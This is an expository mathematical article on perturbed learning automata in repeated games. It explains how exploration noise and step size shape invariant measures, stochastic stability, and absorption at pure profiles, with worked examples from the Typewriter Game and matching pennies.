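# Invariant measures of perturbed learning in games, and why small exploration noise rules out mixed strategy profiles

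## The game, the learning rule and the Markov chain

Game theory studies situations in which what a player gains from a choice depends on what others choose. Much of it concerns equilibria, which are combinations of choices that no player has a reason to leave. The theory of learning in games studies whether players who repeat one game many times, adjusting their behaviour by some simple rule, reach an equilibrium, and which one they reach. Among the simplest rules are reinforcement rules, under which a player who has just taken an action becomes more likely to take it again, and the increase is larger when the payoff is higher. The player needs to see only its own actions and payoffs. Economists have used such rules to model human learning, and engineers use them to coordinate devices that cannot observe one another.

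Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, names two difficulties in analysing where such players end up: ruling out convergence to pure strategies that are not Nash equilibria, and ruling out convergence to mixed strategy profiles, in which at least one player keeps randomising. Both are affected by exploration noise, a small probability λ that a player ignores its habits and picks an action at random. With this noise, the process has a single long-run distribution, its invariant measure, and the problem becomes finding where that measure concentrates. The result also depends on the step size ε, which is also small and sets how far each round moves a player's habits. Sending λ to zero at a fixed ε can give the opposite result from sending ε to zero at a fixed λ.

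### Games and equilibria

A finite game consists of n players, a finite set of actions A_i for each player i, and a payoff function u_i for each player. An action profile α = (α_1, …, α_n) lists one action per player, and u_i(α) is player i's payoff when the players choose α. A strategy x_i assigns a probability to each action in A_i. It is pure if one action has probability 1 and mixed otherwise. A strategy profile x = (x_1, …, x_n) is pure if every strategy in it is pure and mixed otherwise. If a player has two actions, the possible strategies form a line segment with the pure strategies at its ends. If a player has three, they form a triangle with the pure strategies at its corners. Such a shape is called a simplex, and its corners are called vertices.

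In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its expected payoff by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is strict if every such change lowers the player's expected payoff. Only pure profiles can be strict equilibria, because a player that mixes in equilibrium gets the same expected payoff from each action it uses and could drop one of them without lowering its payoff.

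A better reply is a change of action by one player that strictly raises that player's payoff. A pure profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player has a better reply to it. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) defines a weakly acyclic game as one in which, from every action profile, some sequence of better replies leads to a pure Nash equilibrium.

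The Typewriter Game, an example from *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer, 2011), is weakly acyclic. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| Typewriter Game | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Row plays B | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are strict Nash equilibria. From (A,B), the row player has a better reply that leads to (B,B), and the column player has one that leads to (A,A). The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the column player plays A with probability p, the row player's expected payoff is 2 + 2p from A and 3 − p from B, and these are equal at p = 1/3. When both players play A with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 8/3, which is less than the payoff at either pure equilibrium.

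Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1.

| Matching pennies | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

At every pure profile the loser has a better reply, and these better replies form a cycle through all four pure profiles. The only equilibrium is mixed, with each player choosing each action with probability 1/2.

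### The learning rule

Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, calls the rule perturbed learning automata. Every player carries a strategy x_i from one round to the next, and each round has three steps.

1. Player i draws an action. With probability 1 − λ it draws from x_i. With probability λ it trembles: it ignores x_i and picks one of its actions uniformly at random.
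2. The draws of all the players make up an action profile α, and player i receives u_i(α).
3. Player i replaces x_i by x_i + ε · u_i(α) · (e_played − x_i), where e_played is the pure strategy that puts probability 1 on the action it has just played.

Player i thus takes action a with probability (1 − λ) · x_ia + λ/|A_i|, where x_ia is the probability of a under x_i and |A_i| is the number of actions available to player i. Even if x_ia is close to zero, the player still takes a with probability at least λ/|A_i|. A tremble changes only which action is drawn, and step 3 reinforces that action in full, like any other.

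Suppose both players start the Typewriter Game at (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, and both play A. Each gets a payoff of 4, so ε · u_i = 0.4, and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.7. If the row player then plays A again and the column player plays B, both get 2, the worst payoff in the game, and ε · u_i is 0.2. The row player's probability of A rises to 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.76. The column player's probability of B also rises, from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.44, even though A would have given a payoff of 4. The rule does not compare an action with its alternatives. Better actions become more likely only on average, because higher payoffs produce larger steps.

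Step 3 is equivalent to replacing x_i with (1 − ε·u_i) · x_i + ε·u_i · e_played, a weighted average of the old strategy and the action just played. The weights make sense only if ε · u_i(α) lies between 0 and 1, which Chasparis assumes for every player and every profile. With ε = 0.3, a payoff of 4 would lower the other action's probability from 0.5 to −0.1. ε must therefore be below 1/4 in the Typewriter Game and below 1/2 in matching pennies.

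The lower bound means that all payoffs must be positive, so every action, good or bad, reinforces itself. As Chasparis and colleagues note, a game with negative payoffs has an equivalent with positive ones. The usual matching pennies, for example, has payoffs of 1 and −1, and adding 3 to each and halving gives the 2 and 1 in the table. Adding a positive constant to all payoffs preserves every equilibrium but lengthens every step of the rule, so players can learn at different speeds and along different paths in two games with the same equilibria.

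### Where the rule comes from

The update in step 3 is much older than the exploration in step 1. Chasparis and Shamma (2008), in *Efficient Network Formation by Distributed Reinforcement*, trace it to the linear reward-inaction scheme, which Norman studied in mathematical psychology in 1968 and Shapiro and Narendra brought into engineering in 1969. In the original scheme, each action receives a reward of 1 or 0. The learner shifts probability towards the action after a 1 and leaves its probabilities unchanged after a 0. Engineers call devices of this general kind learning automata. Perturbed learning automata use the same formula but allow the reward to be any positive number.

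Economists arrived at nearly the same formula. The model in Cross's *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (1973) corresponds to ε = 1 with payoffs of at most 1. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Borgers and Sarin, 1997) applies a 1950s learning theory by the psychologists Bush and Mosteller to games, and shows that its continuous-time limit is the replicator dynamics. In this differential equation from evolutionary game theory, an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff.

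Other economists wanted models that fit human behaviour. Arthur (1993), in *On Designing Economic Agents That Behave Like Human Agents*, calibrated a learning algorithm against data from psychological experiments. Its step size is 1/(c·t^ν + u_i) instead of the constant ε, where c is a positive constant, ν is between 0 and 1, and t is the round number. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used simple learning models of the same family to track how people played three experimental games.

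The version that Erev and Roth (1998) tested on a large set of experiments in *Predicting How People Play Games* works like an urn. A player keeps a weight for each action, adds each payoff to the weight of the action that earned it, and plays the actions in proportion to their weights. If the weights total V and an action with probability p earns u, its new probability is (pV + u)/(V + u), which equals p + u·(1 − p)/(V + u). This is step 3 with a step size of 1/(V + u), so the steps shrink as payoffs accumulate. Once V has reached 300, a payoff of 3 moves the strategy about a hundredth of the way towards the action played, whereas with a constant ε of 0.1 it moves the strategy three tenths of the way in every round. With a constant step size, older payoffs gradually lose influence, so the player can still adapt when the game changes. However, the randomness in the strategies never averages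 out, so the analysis has to deal with a distribution over states.

Erev and Roth had already found that adding "experimentation" to their model improved its predictions. Chasparis and Shamma introduced the uniform tremble with probability λ. Later papers credit it to their 2012 paper, *Distributed Dynamic Reinforcement of Efficient Outcomes in Multiagent Coordination and Network Formation*, but the same term already appears in their 2008 conference paper, where they call it the main difference from the reward-inaction scheme. The 2008 paper still used a step size that shrank as 1/(k + 1) in round k. Chasparis's two 2017 papers study exploration with a constant step size, and the results on invariant measures all depend on that combination.

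### The Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The learning rule has this property if the state includes the players' strategies. Chasparis defines the state as z = (α, x), where α is the action profile just played and x contains each player's current strategy. The strategies x determine the probabilities of the next action profile, and x and that next profile together determine the next strategies. The α in the current state doesn't affect the next state and only records what the players are doing.

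There are finitely many action profiles, but probabilities vary continuously, so the chain moves on a continuous space. In the two running games, each player's strategy is described by one number between 0 and 1, and the state space consists of four copies of a square, one for each action profile. In a pure-strategy state, every player's strategy puts probability 1 on the action that player is playing. Each square has exactly one pure-strategy state, at a corner.

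The transition function P_λ(z, D) is the probability that the chain moves from state z to a state in the set D in one round. Each action profile leads to exactly one next state, so P_λ(z, D) is the sum of the probabilities of the action profiles that lead to a state in D. For example, if both players of the Typewriter Game have the strategy (0.7, 0.3), with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, each plays A with probability 0.98 · 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.696. With probability 0.696², about 0.48, both play A and the chain moves to the state with actions (A,A) and both strategies at (0.82, 0.18). The unperturbed process is the same chain with λ = 0.

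If the starting state is random with distribution μ, then after one round the state lies in a set D with probability ∫ μ(dz) P_λ(z, D). If this new distribution is also μ, then μ is an invariant measure. The simplest example, at λ = 0, puts all the probability on the pure-strategy state at (A,B) in the Typewriter Game. The players repeat (A,B) and their strategies don't change, so the distribution doesn't either. Once λ is positive, this distribution is no longer invariant, because each player trembles into its other action with probability λ/2.

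Chasparis proves that an invariant measure exists by showing that the expected value, one round later, of any bounded continuous function of the state varies continuously with the present state. For λ > 0 there is only one such measure, μ_λ. When the players take the same actions in two copies of the process, the copies draw closer, because step 3 multiplies the gap between player i's strategies in the two copies by 1 − ε·u_i. Exploration keeps the probability of every action profile above a fixed positive level. Together, these facts make the effect of the starting state die out. Over a long run, the share of rounds the chain spends in a set D tends to μ_λ(D), provided the boundary of D has μ_λ-probability zero.

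The support of a probability measure is the smallest closed set that has probability one. For example, the support of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is the whole interval, although each single number has probability zero.

A family of measures converges weakly to a limit measure if the average of every bounded continuous function under the family converges to its average under the limit. For example, as λ goes to 0, the measure that puts all its probability on the strategy (1 − λ, λ) converges weakly to the measure that puts all its probability on (1, 0), even though (1, 0) has probability zero under the first measure for every positive λ.

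## What an invariant measure says about limit points

The claim that learning players "converge" to a strategy profile x* can mean three things. Path convergence, the strictest, means that in a single run the players' strategies eventually stay within any given distance of x*. Time-share convergence requires only that the share of rounds the strategies spend in every neighbourhood of x* tends to 1. Concentration concerns a family of processes, one for each λ > 0, and means that the μ_λ-probability of every neighbourhood of x* tends to 1 as λ goes to 0.

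Path convergence implies time-share convergence, because the rounds before the strategies settle are a vanishing share of a long run. The converse is false. Suppose a player's strategy is (0, 1) in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and (1, 0) in every other round. By round 1,024 the strategy has been (0, 1) in only 11 rounds, about 1% of the total, and that share tends to zero, but the strategy never settles because it keeps returning to (0, 1).

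Neither path convergence nor time-share convergence implies concentration if it holds only at λ = 0. If the players of the Typewriter Game start in the pure-strategy state at (A,B) and never tremble, they repeat (A,B) forever, so both properties hold. But the game stays the same when the two players swap roles, and μ_λ is unique for each positive λ, so it must give matching disjoint neighbourhoods of (A,B) and (B,A) equal probability, at most 1/2 each.

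Concentration doesn't imply the other two properties either. For example, suppose a strategy jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) with probability λ in each round and jumps back with probability 1/2. Its invariant measure gives (1, 0) probability 1/(1 + 2λ), which tends to 1 as λ goes to 0. But at any fixed positive λ, the strategy keeps leaving (1, 0), and its long-run share of time there is below 1.

Perturbed learning automata with λ > 0 likewise have probability zero of converging to any profile, pure or mixed. In every round, player i takes each action with probability at least λ/|A_i|, regardless of history, so with probability one it takes every action infinitely often. If its strategy converged, the length of its updates would have to go to zero. Each update has length ε·u_i times the distance between the strategy and the pure strategy just played, so the strategy would have to converge to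 the pure strategy of every action. This is impossible because it can't converge to two different points.

Time-share convergence fails as well. In the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, when the row player's strategy gives B a probability below 0.2, the player still takes B with probability at least 0.01. Taking B once raises its probability to 0.2 or more, where it stays for at least one round. In the long run, B's probability is therefore below 0.2 in at most 1/1.01 of the rounds, or about 99%.

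This argument relies on trembles that reach every action. Ladjimi and Peigné (2017), in *Iterated function systems with place dependent probabilities*, studied a chain on the interval from 0 to 1. Each round, it picks an end with a probability that depends on its position, then jumps to a uniformly random point between its position and that end. If the chain always picks 0 when it is at 0, but sometimes picks 0 when it is at 1, it converges to 0 with probability one. A player who trembled into only one of two actions would settle on that action in the same way.

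### Existence and uniqueness of μ_λ

Some Markov chains have no invariant measure. One example is the rule on the interval from 0 to 1 that halves every positive number and sends 0 to 1. Repeated halving moves numbers towards 0, so an invariant measure would have to put all its probability at 0, but the rule moves that probability to 1. This can happen because the rule is discontinuous at 0, since positive numbers near 0 stay near 0 while 0 goes to 1.

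Chasparis excludes this for the learning rule by proving the weak Feller property, which is the continuity of next-round expected values described earlier. It holds with and without exploration. The state space is also compact, meaning here that it is closed and bounded, so no probability can escape from it. Existence then follows from a standard averaging argument:

1. Start the chain anywhere and average its distributions over rounds 1 to T.
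2. Move this average forward by one round. The distribution of round T + 1 replaces that of round 1, so no probability changes by more than 1/T.
3. Let T grow. Compactness ensures that some sequence of these averages converges weakly, and the weak Feller property ensures that one more round leaves the limit unchanged.

Chasparis (2025) asserts that an extension of the rule with noisy payoffs has the strong Feller property, which means that even for a discontinuous function of the state, the expected value one round later varies continuously with the current state. This property fails without payoff noise. The chain can then reach only finitely many states from a given profile in one round, and the slightest change of profile shifts them all, so the probability of reaching one exact state can drop abruptly to zero. The argument that an invariant measure exists requires only the weak Feller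 property.

The invariant measure is unique only with exploration. At λ = 0, any measure concentrated on a single pure-strategy state is invariant, and so is every weighted average of such measures. For λ > 0, uniqueness follows from the theory of iterated function systems. An iterated function system is a set of maps from a space to itself, one of which is drawn at random each round. In perturbed learning automata, each action profile α defines a map that moves each player i's strategy a fraction ε·u_i(α) of the way towards the action i played. The probabilities of the maps are place-dependent, meaning that they vary with the current strategies.

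Barnsley, Demko and colleagues (1988) proved the standard theorem for such systems in *Invariant measures for Markov processes arising from iterated function systems*. As given in the survey *Iterated Function Systems* (2022), the theorem is that a system on a compact space has exactly one invariant measure if its maps contract distances on average and its probabilities are Dini continuous, a condition slightly stronger than continuity. These two conditions aren't enough. The unperturbed process satisfies both, since all its maps contract and its probabilities are polynomials, but its probabilities have no positive lower bound and it has many invariant measures.

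Ladjimi and Peigné make such a bound explicit. Perturbed learning automata with λ > 0 meet all the conditions of their theorem:

- The maps must contract distances on average. Here every map does, by the factor 1 − ε·u_i(α) for player i.
- The probabilities must vary smoothly with position. Here each is a product of terms that are linear in the players' strategies.
- Some fixed collection of maps must have at least a fixed positive probability everywhere, and applying these maps repeatedly must be able to bring all points together. Here every action profile has at least the product of the players' λ/|A_i| as its probability, and repeating one profile sends all strategies towards the same corner.

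The theorem also gives a speed: the influence of the starting state on the average of any sufficiently smooth function dies out geometrically.

A numerical version of the earlier comparison of two copies shows why the lower bound matters. Suppose two copies of the Typewriter Game, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, start from different strategies, and their random draws are linked so that they choose the same actions as often as their probabilities allow. For each player, the copies choose differently with probability 0.98 times the gap between their probabilities of A. This gap is at most 1, so both players' choices agree across the copies with probability at least 0.02² = 0.0004.

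Each round in which the two copies choose the same action profile shrinks the gaps between their strategies to at most 0.8 of their size. After 20 such rounds in a row, each gap is below 0.012, and the chance of any later disagreement is below 12%. Such a run may take very long to occur, but the number of rounds is unlimited, so with probability one the copies always agree from some round on, and the gaps shrink to zero. If the copies start from two invariant measures, each copy's distribution stays the same in every round, so the two measures must be equal. The argument fails at λ = 0, because copies at different corners never choose the same action profile.

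Uniqueness also requires smoothness. *Place-dependent random iterations of functions* gives smoothness conditions for it and contrasts them with an example by Bramson and Kalikow, in which positive and continuous probabilities allow more than one invariant measure.

### From the invariant measure to time shares

The measure μ_λ matches long-run time shares because of an ergodic theorem. MathWorld's *Birkhoff's Ergodic Theorem* states that, for almost every starting point, the long-run average of a function along a path equals its average under the invariant measure. The process must be ergodic, meaning it doesn't split into separate parts with their own long-run behaviour. A unique invariant measure guarantees ergodicity.

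Birkhoff's theorem covers almost every starting point, which allows exceptions on a set of μ_λ-probability zero. The pure-strategy states form such a set, so the theorem alone doesn't cover players who start with fixed habits. For maps that contract on average and are chosen with position-dependent probabilities, Elton (1987), in *An ergodic theorem for iterated maps*, proved that time averages converge with probability one to the same constant from any starting point. The share of time play spends in a set therefore matches the set's μ_λ-probability wherever the players start, provided the set's boundary has μ_λ-probability zero.

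Chasparis combines this with a theorem that μ_λ converges weakly, as λ goes to 0, to a measure μ̂ on the pure-strategy states. Write P_λ^k(z, O) for the probability that the chain is in the set O after k rounds from z. Then

lim_{λ→0} lim_{t→∞} (1/t) · Σ_{k=0}^{t−1} P_λ^k(z, O) = μ̂(O),

provided that the boundary of O has μ̂-probability zero. To see why the condition is necessary, let O consist of a single pure-strategy state with positive μ̂-probability. This one-point set is its own boundary. The left side is zero, because μ_λ gives the point probability zero for every positive λ, while the right side is positive. A small disc around the state causes no such problem.

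The theorem should require that the boundary of O contain no pure-strategy states. Both the journal paper that proves it and Chasparis's 2025 paper mistakenly require the boundary to contain at least one. Containing none is sufficient because μ̂ puts all its probability on the pure-strategy states.

The order of the two limits matters. Suppose the Typewriter Game starts in the pure-strategy state at (A,B) with λ = 0.0001. The probability that the players play (A,B) in all of the first 1,000 rounds is (1 − 0.00005)^2000, or about 0.90. For any fixed number of rounds, this probability approaches 1 as λ goes to 0. If the number of rounds goes to infinity first, the share of time near (A,B) can't exceed 1/2 in the limit, by the symmetry between the players. μ̂ therefore describes play only over horizons much longer than 1/λ rounds, and the geometric convergence in Ladjimi and Peigné's theorem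 slows as λ falls.

### The support and stochastic stability

In the journal paper, Chasparis summarises the result by writing that the support of the invariant measure "coincides with the set of pure strategy profiles". Chasparis similarly writes in the conference version that "only the pure-strategy profiles belong to its support". Both statements are wrong for μ_λ at any positive λ and can hold only for the limit μ̂.

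At positive λ, the pure-strategy states have probability zero. Let V be the set of states in which player i, who has at least two actions, puts probability 1 on action a. Each update multiplies the probabilities of the unplayed actions by 1 − ε·u_i, which is positive, so a positive probability never becomes exactly zero. Once a tremble has moved a strategy off its vertex, the strategy can come close again but never returns exactly. The chain can be in V only if it was there one round earlier and player i has played a again, which has probability 1 − λ + λ/|A_i|. Invariance then gives

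μ_λ(V) = (1 − λ + λ/|A_i|) · μ_λ(V),

and since the factor is below 1, μ_λ(V) must be zero.

The pure-strategy states still belong to the support of μ_λ, because the players can repeat any action profile long enough to come arbitrarily close to its corner. But in the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1, every strategy profile, including the mixed equilibrium, belongs to the support of the distribution of x under μ_λ, for every λ > 0.

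The strategy profiles form a square with sides of length 1. The map for the action profile (A,A) shrinks it to a square with sides of 0.6 in one corner. The map for (B,B) gives sides of 0.7, and the maps for the other two action profiles give 0.8. The four smaller squares cover the original, so every strategy profile is the result of updating some strategy profile. Tracing a target back through 21 updates gives a sequence of 21 action profiles that takes the players, from any start, to within 0.01 of the target in each player's probability of A. With λ = 0.02, each action profile in the sequence has probability at least 0.0001, so the whole sequence has probability at least 10^−84. Membership of the support requires only that such probabilities be positive, however small.

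A related chain has an invariant measure with an exact formula. *On the asymptotic behavior of the Diaconis and Freedman's chain* (Peigné and Tran, 2020) studies a point that moves towards a randomly chosen vertex of a simplex and covers a uniformly random fraction of the distance. In one case, the point moves towards vertex a with probability (1 − λ)·x_a + λ/m, which is also the probability that a single player with m actions and exploration rate λ chooses action a. The chain differs from perturbed learning automata only in its random step, which doesn't depend on payoffs.

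Its unique invariant measure is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to λ/m. For two actions, the density at x is proportional to (x(1 − x))^(λ/2 − 1). This is positive strictly between 0 and 1, so the support is the whole interval for every positive λ, and each endpoint has probability zero. But the probability of lying within 0.01 of an endpoint is about 95.5% at λ = 0.02 and about 99.5% at λ = 0.002. As λ goes to 0, the measures converge weakly to one with probability 1/2 at each endpoint, whose support is just those two points.

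The same distinction affects the definition of stochastic stability. Chasparis calls a state z stochastically stable if the lower limit of μ_λ(z), as λ goes to 0, is positive. No state meets this definition as written. A pure-strategy state has probability zero at every positive λ, and the probability of any other single state tends to zero because μ̂ gives it none. The definition works if z is instead called stochastically stable when the μ_λ-probability of every neighbourhood of z has a positive lower limit. Because μ_λ converges weakly to μ̂, these are exactly the states in the support of μ̂. In 2025 Chasparis repeats the pointwise definition but later uses "stochastically stable states" for the support of the limit measure, which matches the neighbourhood definition.

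### Strategies and frequencies of actions

μ_λ is a distribution over states, whereas a mixed strategy is a distribution over actions. Averaging can make the two look alike. Suppose that the players of the Typewriter Game spent half their time in the pure-strategy state at (A,A) and half in the one at (B,B). Each would play A in half of all rounds, as a player with the strategy (0.5, 0.5) does. But they would always coordinate and earn 3.5 per round on average. Two players who really held the strategy (0.5, 0.5) would miscoordinate half the time and expect only 2.75.

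The difference appears even with one player. In Peigné and Tran's chain with two actions and λ = 0.02, each action occurs in half of all rounds, but the player repeats the previous action about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for a player who tosses a fair coin every round. In matching pennies, even the frequencies of the four action profiles can equal those of the mixed equilibrium while both strategies are almost always nearly pure. So if a mixed profile is ruled out as a point of concentration, the players do not persistently use that profile, but their average play may still have the same frequencies.

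## Learning without exploration: absorption at a pure profile, Nash or not

When λ is zero, player i takes each action with exactly the probability that its strategy x_i assigns to it. If the step size ε is fixed and payoffs are positive, then with probability one the players of this unperturbed process repeat a single action profile from some round on, and their strategies converge to the corresponding corner. This path convergence cannot happen at any positive λ. The proof does not require the final profile to be a Nash equilibrium.

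### Repeating one profile forever

Suppose the players play the profile α in one round after another. Each repetition multiplies the probability that player i departs from α by 1 − ε·u_i(α). If player i starts with probability p_i on its action in α, its probability of departing after k repetitions is (1 − p_i)(1 − ε·u_i(α))^k. The players therefore play α in every round with probability

∏_i ∏_{k=0}^{∞} [1 − (1 − p_i)(1 − ε·u_i(α))^k].

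An infinite product can be zero even if all its factors are positive. For example, a player who departs with probability 1/10 in every round lasts k rounds with probability 0.9^k, which tends to zero. If every factor is positive, the product is positive exactly when the departure probabilities have a finite sum. Here they form a geometric series with sum (1 − p_i)/(ε·u_i(α)), so the product is positive if every p_i is positive.

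For a player with two actions, p_i = 1/2 and ε·u_i(α) = 0.1, the factors are 0.5, 0.55, 0.595 and so on, rising towards 1. The player keeps its action for ten rounds with probability 0.017 and forever with probability 0.0028, so about one in six players who keep their action for ten rounds never change it. Two such players both keep their actions forever with probability 0.0028², or about 8 in a million. These probabilities depend heavily on the step size. With ε·u_i(α) = 0.01, a single player keeps its action forever with probability about 5 · 10^−26.

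In the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1, payoffs of 2 to 4 make the steps larger. If both players start at (0.5, 0.5), they play (A,A) in every round with probability 4.7% and (B,B) with probability 1.8%. The probability is 0.26% for each of the miscoordinated profiles, (A,B) and (B,A). In the remaining 93% of runs, at least one player changes its action before they settle.

### A lower bound that holds from every state

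The product tends to zero as any p_i does, so it doesn't yet show that the players must settle. That requires a positive bound that holds whatever the strategies are, and the players' most likely actions provide one. A player with |A_i| actions gives the most likely of them a probability of at least 1/|A_i|. Let h be the smallest value of ε·u_i(α) over all players and profiles. From any state, the players play the profile made up of their most likely actions in every future round with probability at least

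c = ∏_i ∏_{k=0}^{∞} [1 − (1 − 1/|A_i|)(1 − h)^k] > 0.

This number depends on the game and on ε, but not on the strategies. In the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1, h is 0.2 and c is about 0.0026. The rest of the proof uses repeated attempts:

1. Fix the profile of the players' most likely actions, breaking ties in any way. The attempt succeeds if the players play this profile in every round from now on.
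2. If a player departs, the attempt has failed after finitely many rounds. Start a new one from the strategies the players hold at that point.
3. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least c, whatever happened before it. The first m attempts therefore all fail with probability at most (1 − c)^m, which tends to zero.

With probability one, some attempt succeeds. In the Typewriter Game, the probability that 3,000 attempts all fail is below 0.04%. Failed attempts tend to be short, because the probability that an attempt first fails after k repetitions is at most n·(1 − h)^k, where n is the number of players. The expected number of rounds before the players settle is therefore finite. Once they settle, their strategies converge to the corresponding corner.

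The published proof of this result has a minor gap. In the journal paper, Chasparis claims that the probability of repeating the action profile recorded in the current state forever has a positive lower bound over all states. But a state can record an action to which the player's strategy gives probability zero, in which case the player is certain to play a different action next. Chasparis assumes that the recorded actions have positive probability, but takes the lower bound over a set that includes states where some have probability zero. The claim still holds for every state the chain can occupy after its first round, because the update raises the probability of the action just played to at least ε·u_i.

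The conference version has a different problem. Chasparis shows there that players who haven't settled have a positive probability, in any round, of switching to a new profile and keeping it. This doesn't guarantee that they eventually settle. If the probability were 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second and so on, they might well never settle. The bound c rules this out because it is the same for every attempt.

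### What positive payoffs do

If every payoff is zero, the update in step 3 of the learning rule changes nothing, so the players keep whatever strategies they start with, even mixed ones. Every strategy profile x therefore has an invariant measure under which the players' strategies stay at x and they draw their actions from x.

When some payoffs are zero, the effect is more selective. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the Typewriter Game gives each player 2 at (A,A), 1 at (B,B), and 0 when they miscoordinate. The equilibria and better replies don't change. But when the players play (A,B), their strategies don't move, so the probability of leaving that profile doesn't shrink. Players who start with mixed strategies will therefore eventually leave it.

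Their strategies can't approach the (A,B) corner in any other way either. Only (A,A) and (B,B) now change the strategies, and each moves both players in the same direction. With ε = 0.1, playing (A,A) multiplies the gap between the two players' probabilities of A by 0.8, and playing (B,B) multiplies it by 0.9. The gap is 1 at the (A,B) corner, so players who start with a smaller gap can't converge to it. In the original game, the players can get stuck at (A,B) because it pays them 2 instead of 0. Adding a constant to all payoffs can therefore change whether the players can end up outside the equilibria.

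### Many invariant measures and no selection

At λ = 0 every pure-strategy state is absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves it, so every weighting of these states is invariant. The absorption result shows that there are no other invariant measures. If the starting state is drawn from an invariant measure μ, the probability that the state is farther than a fixed distance δ > 0 from every pure-strategy state is the same in every round. This probability also tends to zero over time, because the players settle and their strategies converge, so it must be zero from the start. This holds for every δ > 0, so μ puts all its probability on the pure-strategy states.

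Mixed profiles, including mixed Nash equilibria, therefore have no weight even without exploration. Exploration determines which weighting of the pure profiles applies, because it makes the invariant measure unique. Without it, the final profile depends on where the players start. In the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1, if the row player begins with probability 0.9 on A and the column player with probability 0.9 on B, the probability that they play (A,B) in every round is 36%. It rises to 90% if both starting probabilities are 0.99.

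The final profile also depends on chance. If every player starts by giving every action positive probability, each profile of the game has a positive probability of being the final one, including the profile that is worst for everybody. In a single run, the share of rounds spent at the final profile tends to 1. Another run from the same start can end at a different profile, so watching one run for longer doesn't reveal how likely the other outcomes were.

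### Final profiles that are not equilibria

The absorption result applies to every game with positive payoffs, including matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. In every run, the same player eventually wins every round and gets 2, while the other gets 1. The loser could get 2 by switching actions, but its payoff of 1 reinforces the losing action, and from some round on it never tries the other. If both players start at (0.5, 0.5), each of the four profiles has probability 1/4 of being final, by symmetry.

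Learning can converge to such a profile even though the average update near it leads away. The mean-field equation, a differential equation that follows this average, is accurate for small steps. At λ = 0 it is the replicator dynamics, under which strategies that start near a non-Nash corner, but give every action positive probability, move away from it. For example, take the (A,B) corner of the Typewriter Game with ε = 0.1, and suppose the column player always plays B. Let y be the row player's probability of B, its better reply.

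- With probability 1 − y, the row player plays A and gets 2. Its probability of B falls to 0.8y.
- With probability y, it plays B and gets 3. Its probability of B rises to 0.7y + 0.3.

The expected value of y after the round is 1.1y − 0.1y², so for small y it rises by nearly 10% per round, even though y itself falls by 20% in almost every round. The average rises only because of the rare rounds in which the player tries B, and these may never occur. Starting from y = 0.01, the player never tries B with probability 95%.

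This behaviour was known before the work on perturbed learning automata. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, credit Arthur with showing that a single decision-maker using a constant step size can settle on any suboptimal action. For games, they credit Borgers and Sarin with showing that play may converge to a pure state that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Making payoffs smaller doesn't prevent this as long as they are positive. Chasparis notes that it can still happen under constant steps even if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

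In 2011, Chasparis and colleagues simulated the Typewriter Game without exploration and showed a run that settles at a non-equilibrium profile. The run shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs. The step size in round k was 1/(k^ν + 1), with ν = 0.78, and fell from about 0.14 to 0.045 over the plotted rounds, 10 to 50. Shrinking steps therefore don't guarantee that players avoid non-equilibrium profiles.

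### Step sizes that shrink

The test for the infinite product also applies when the step size shrinks. Players repeat a profile forever with positive probability if each player's departure probabilities under repetition have a finite sum. If the step size is roughly 1/k^ν with ν below 1, a player's departure probability falls like exp(−u·k^(1−ν)/(1 − ν)), where u is the player's payoff at the repeated profile, so the sum is finite for every positive u. If ν = 1, the departure probability falls only like k^(−u), and the sum is finite only if u exceeds 1.

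Chasparis and colleagues explain their simulated run by noting that all payoffs in the Typewriter Game exceed 1. They use this condition for every ν between 1/2 and 1, including 1. It is sufficient throughout that range but necessary only at ν = 1, so with ν = 0.78 the players could have locked in to a pure profile even if the payoffs had been much smaller.

Two rules from economics also have steps that shrink roughly like 1/k. In the urn of Erev and Roth, while a player repeats one action, the weights of the others don't change and the total grows by u per round. The departure probability therefore falls like 1/k. The sum of these probabilities is infinite for every payoff, because a higher payoff makes the total grow faster and the step shrink in proportion. In Arthur's rule with ν = 1, the player rescales the weights after each round so that they total C·k in round k, for a constant C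 > 0. The departure probability then falls like k^(−u/C).

| Rule | Departure probability after many repetitions | Payoffs at which players can repeat a profile forever |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ε | (1 − εu)^k | any positive payoffs |
| Step 1/(k^ν + 1), ν between 1/2 and 1 | about exp(−u·k^(1−ν)/(1 − ν)) | any positive payoffs |
| Step 1/(k + 1) | about k^(−u) | all above 1 |
| Arthur's rule, ν = 1 | about k^(−u/C) | all above C |
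| Urn of Erev and Roth | about 1/k | none |

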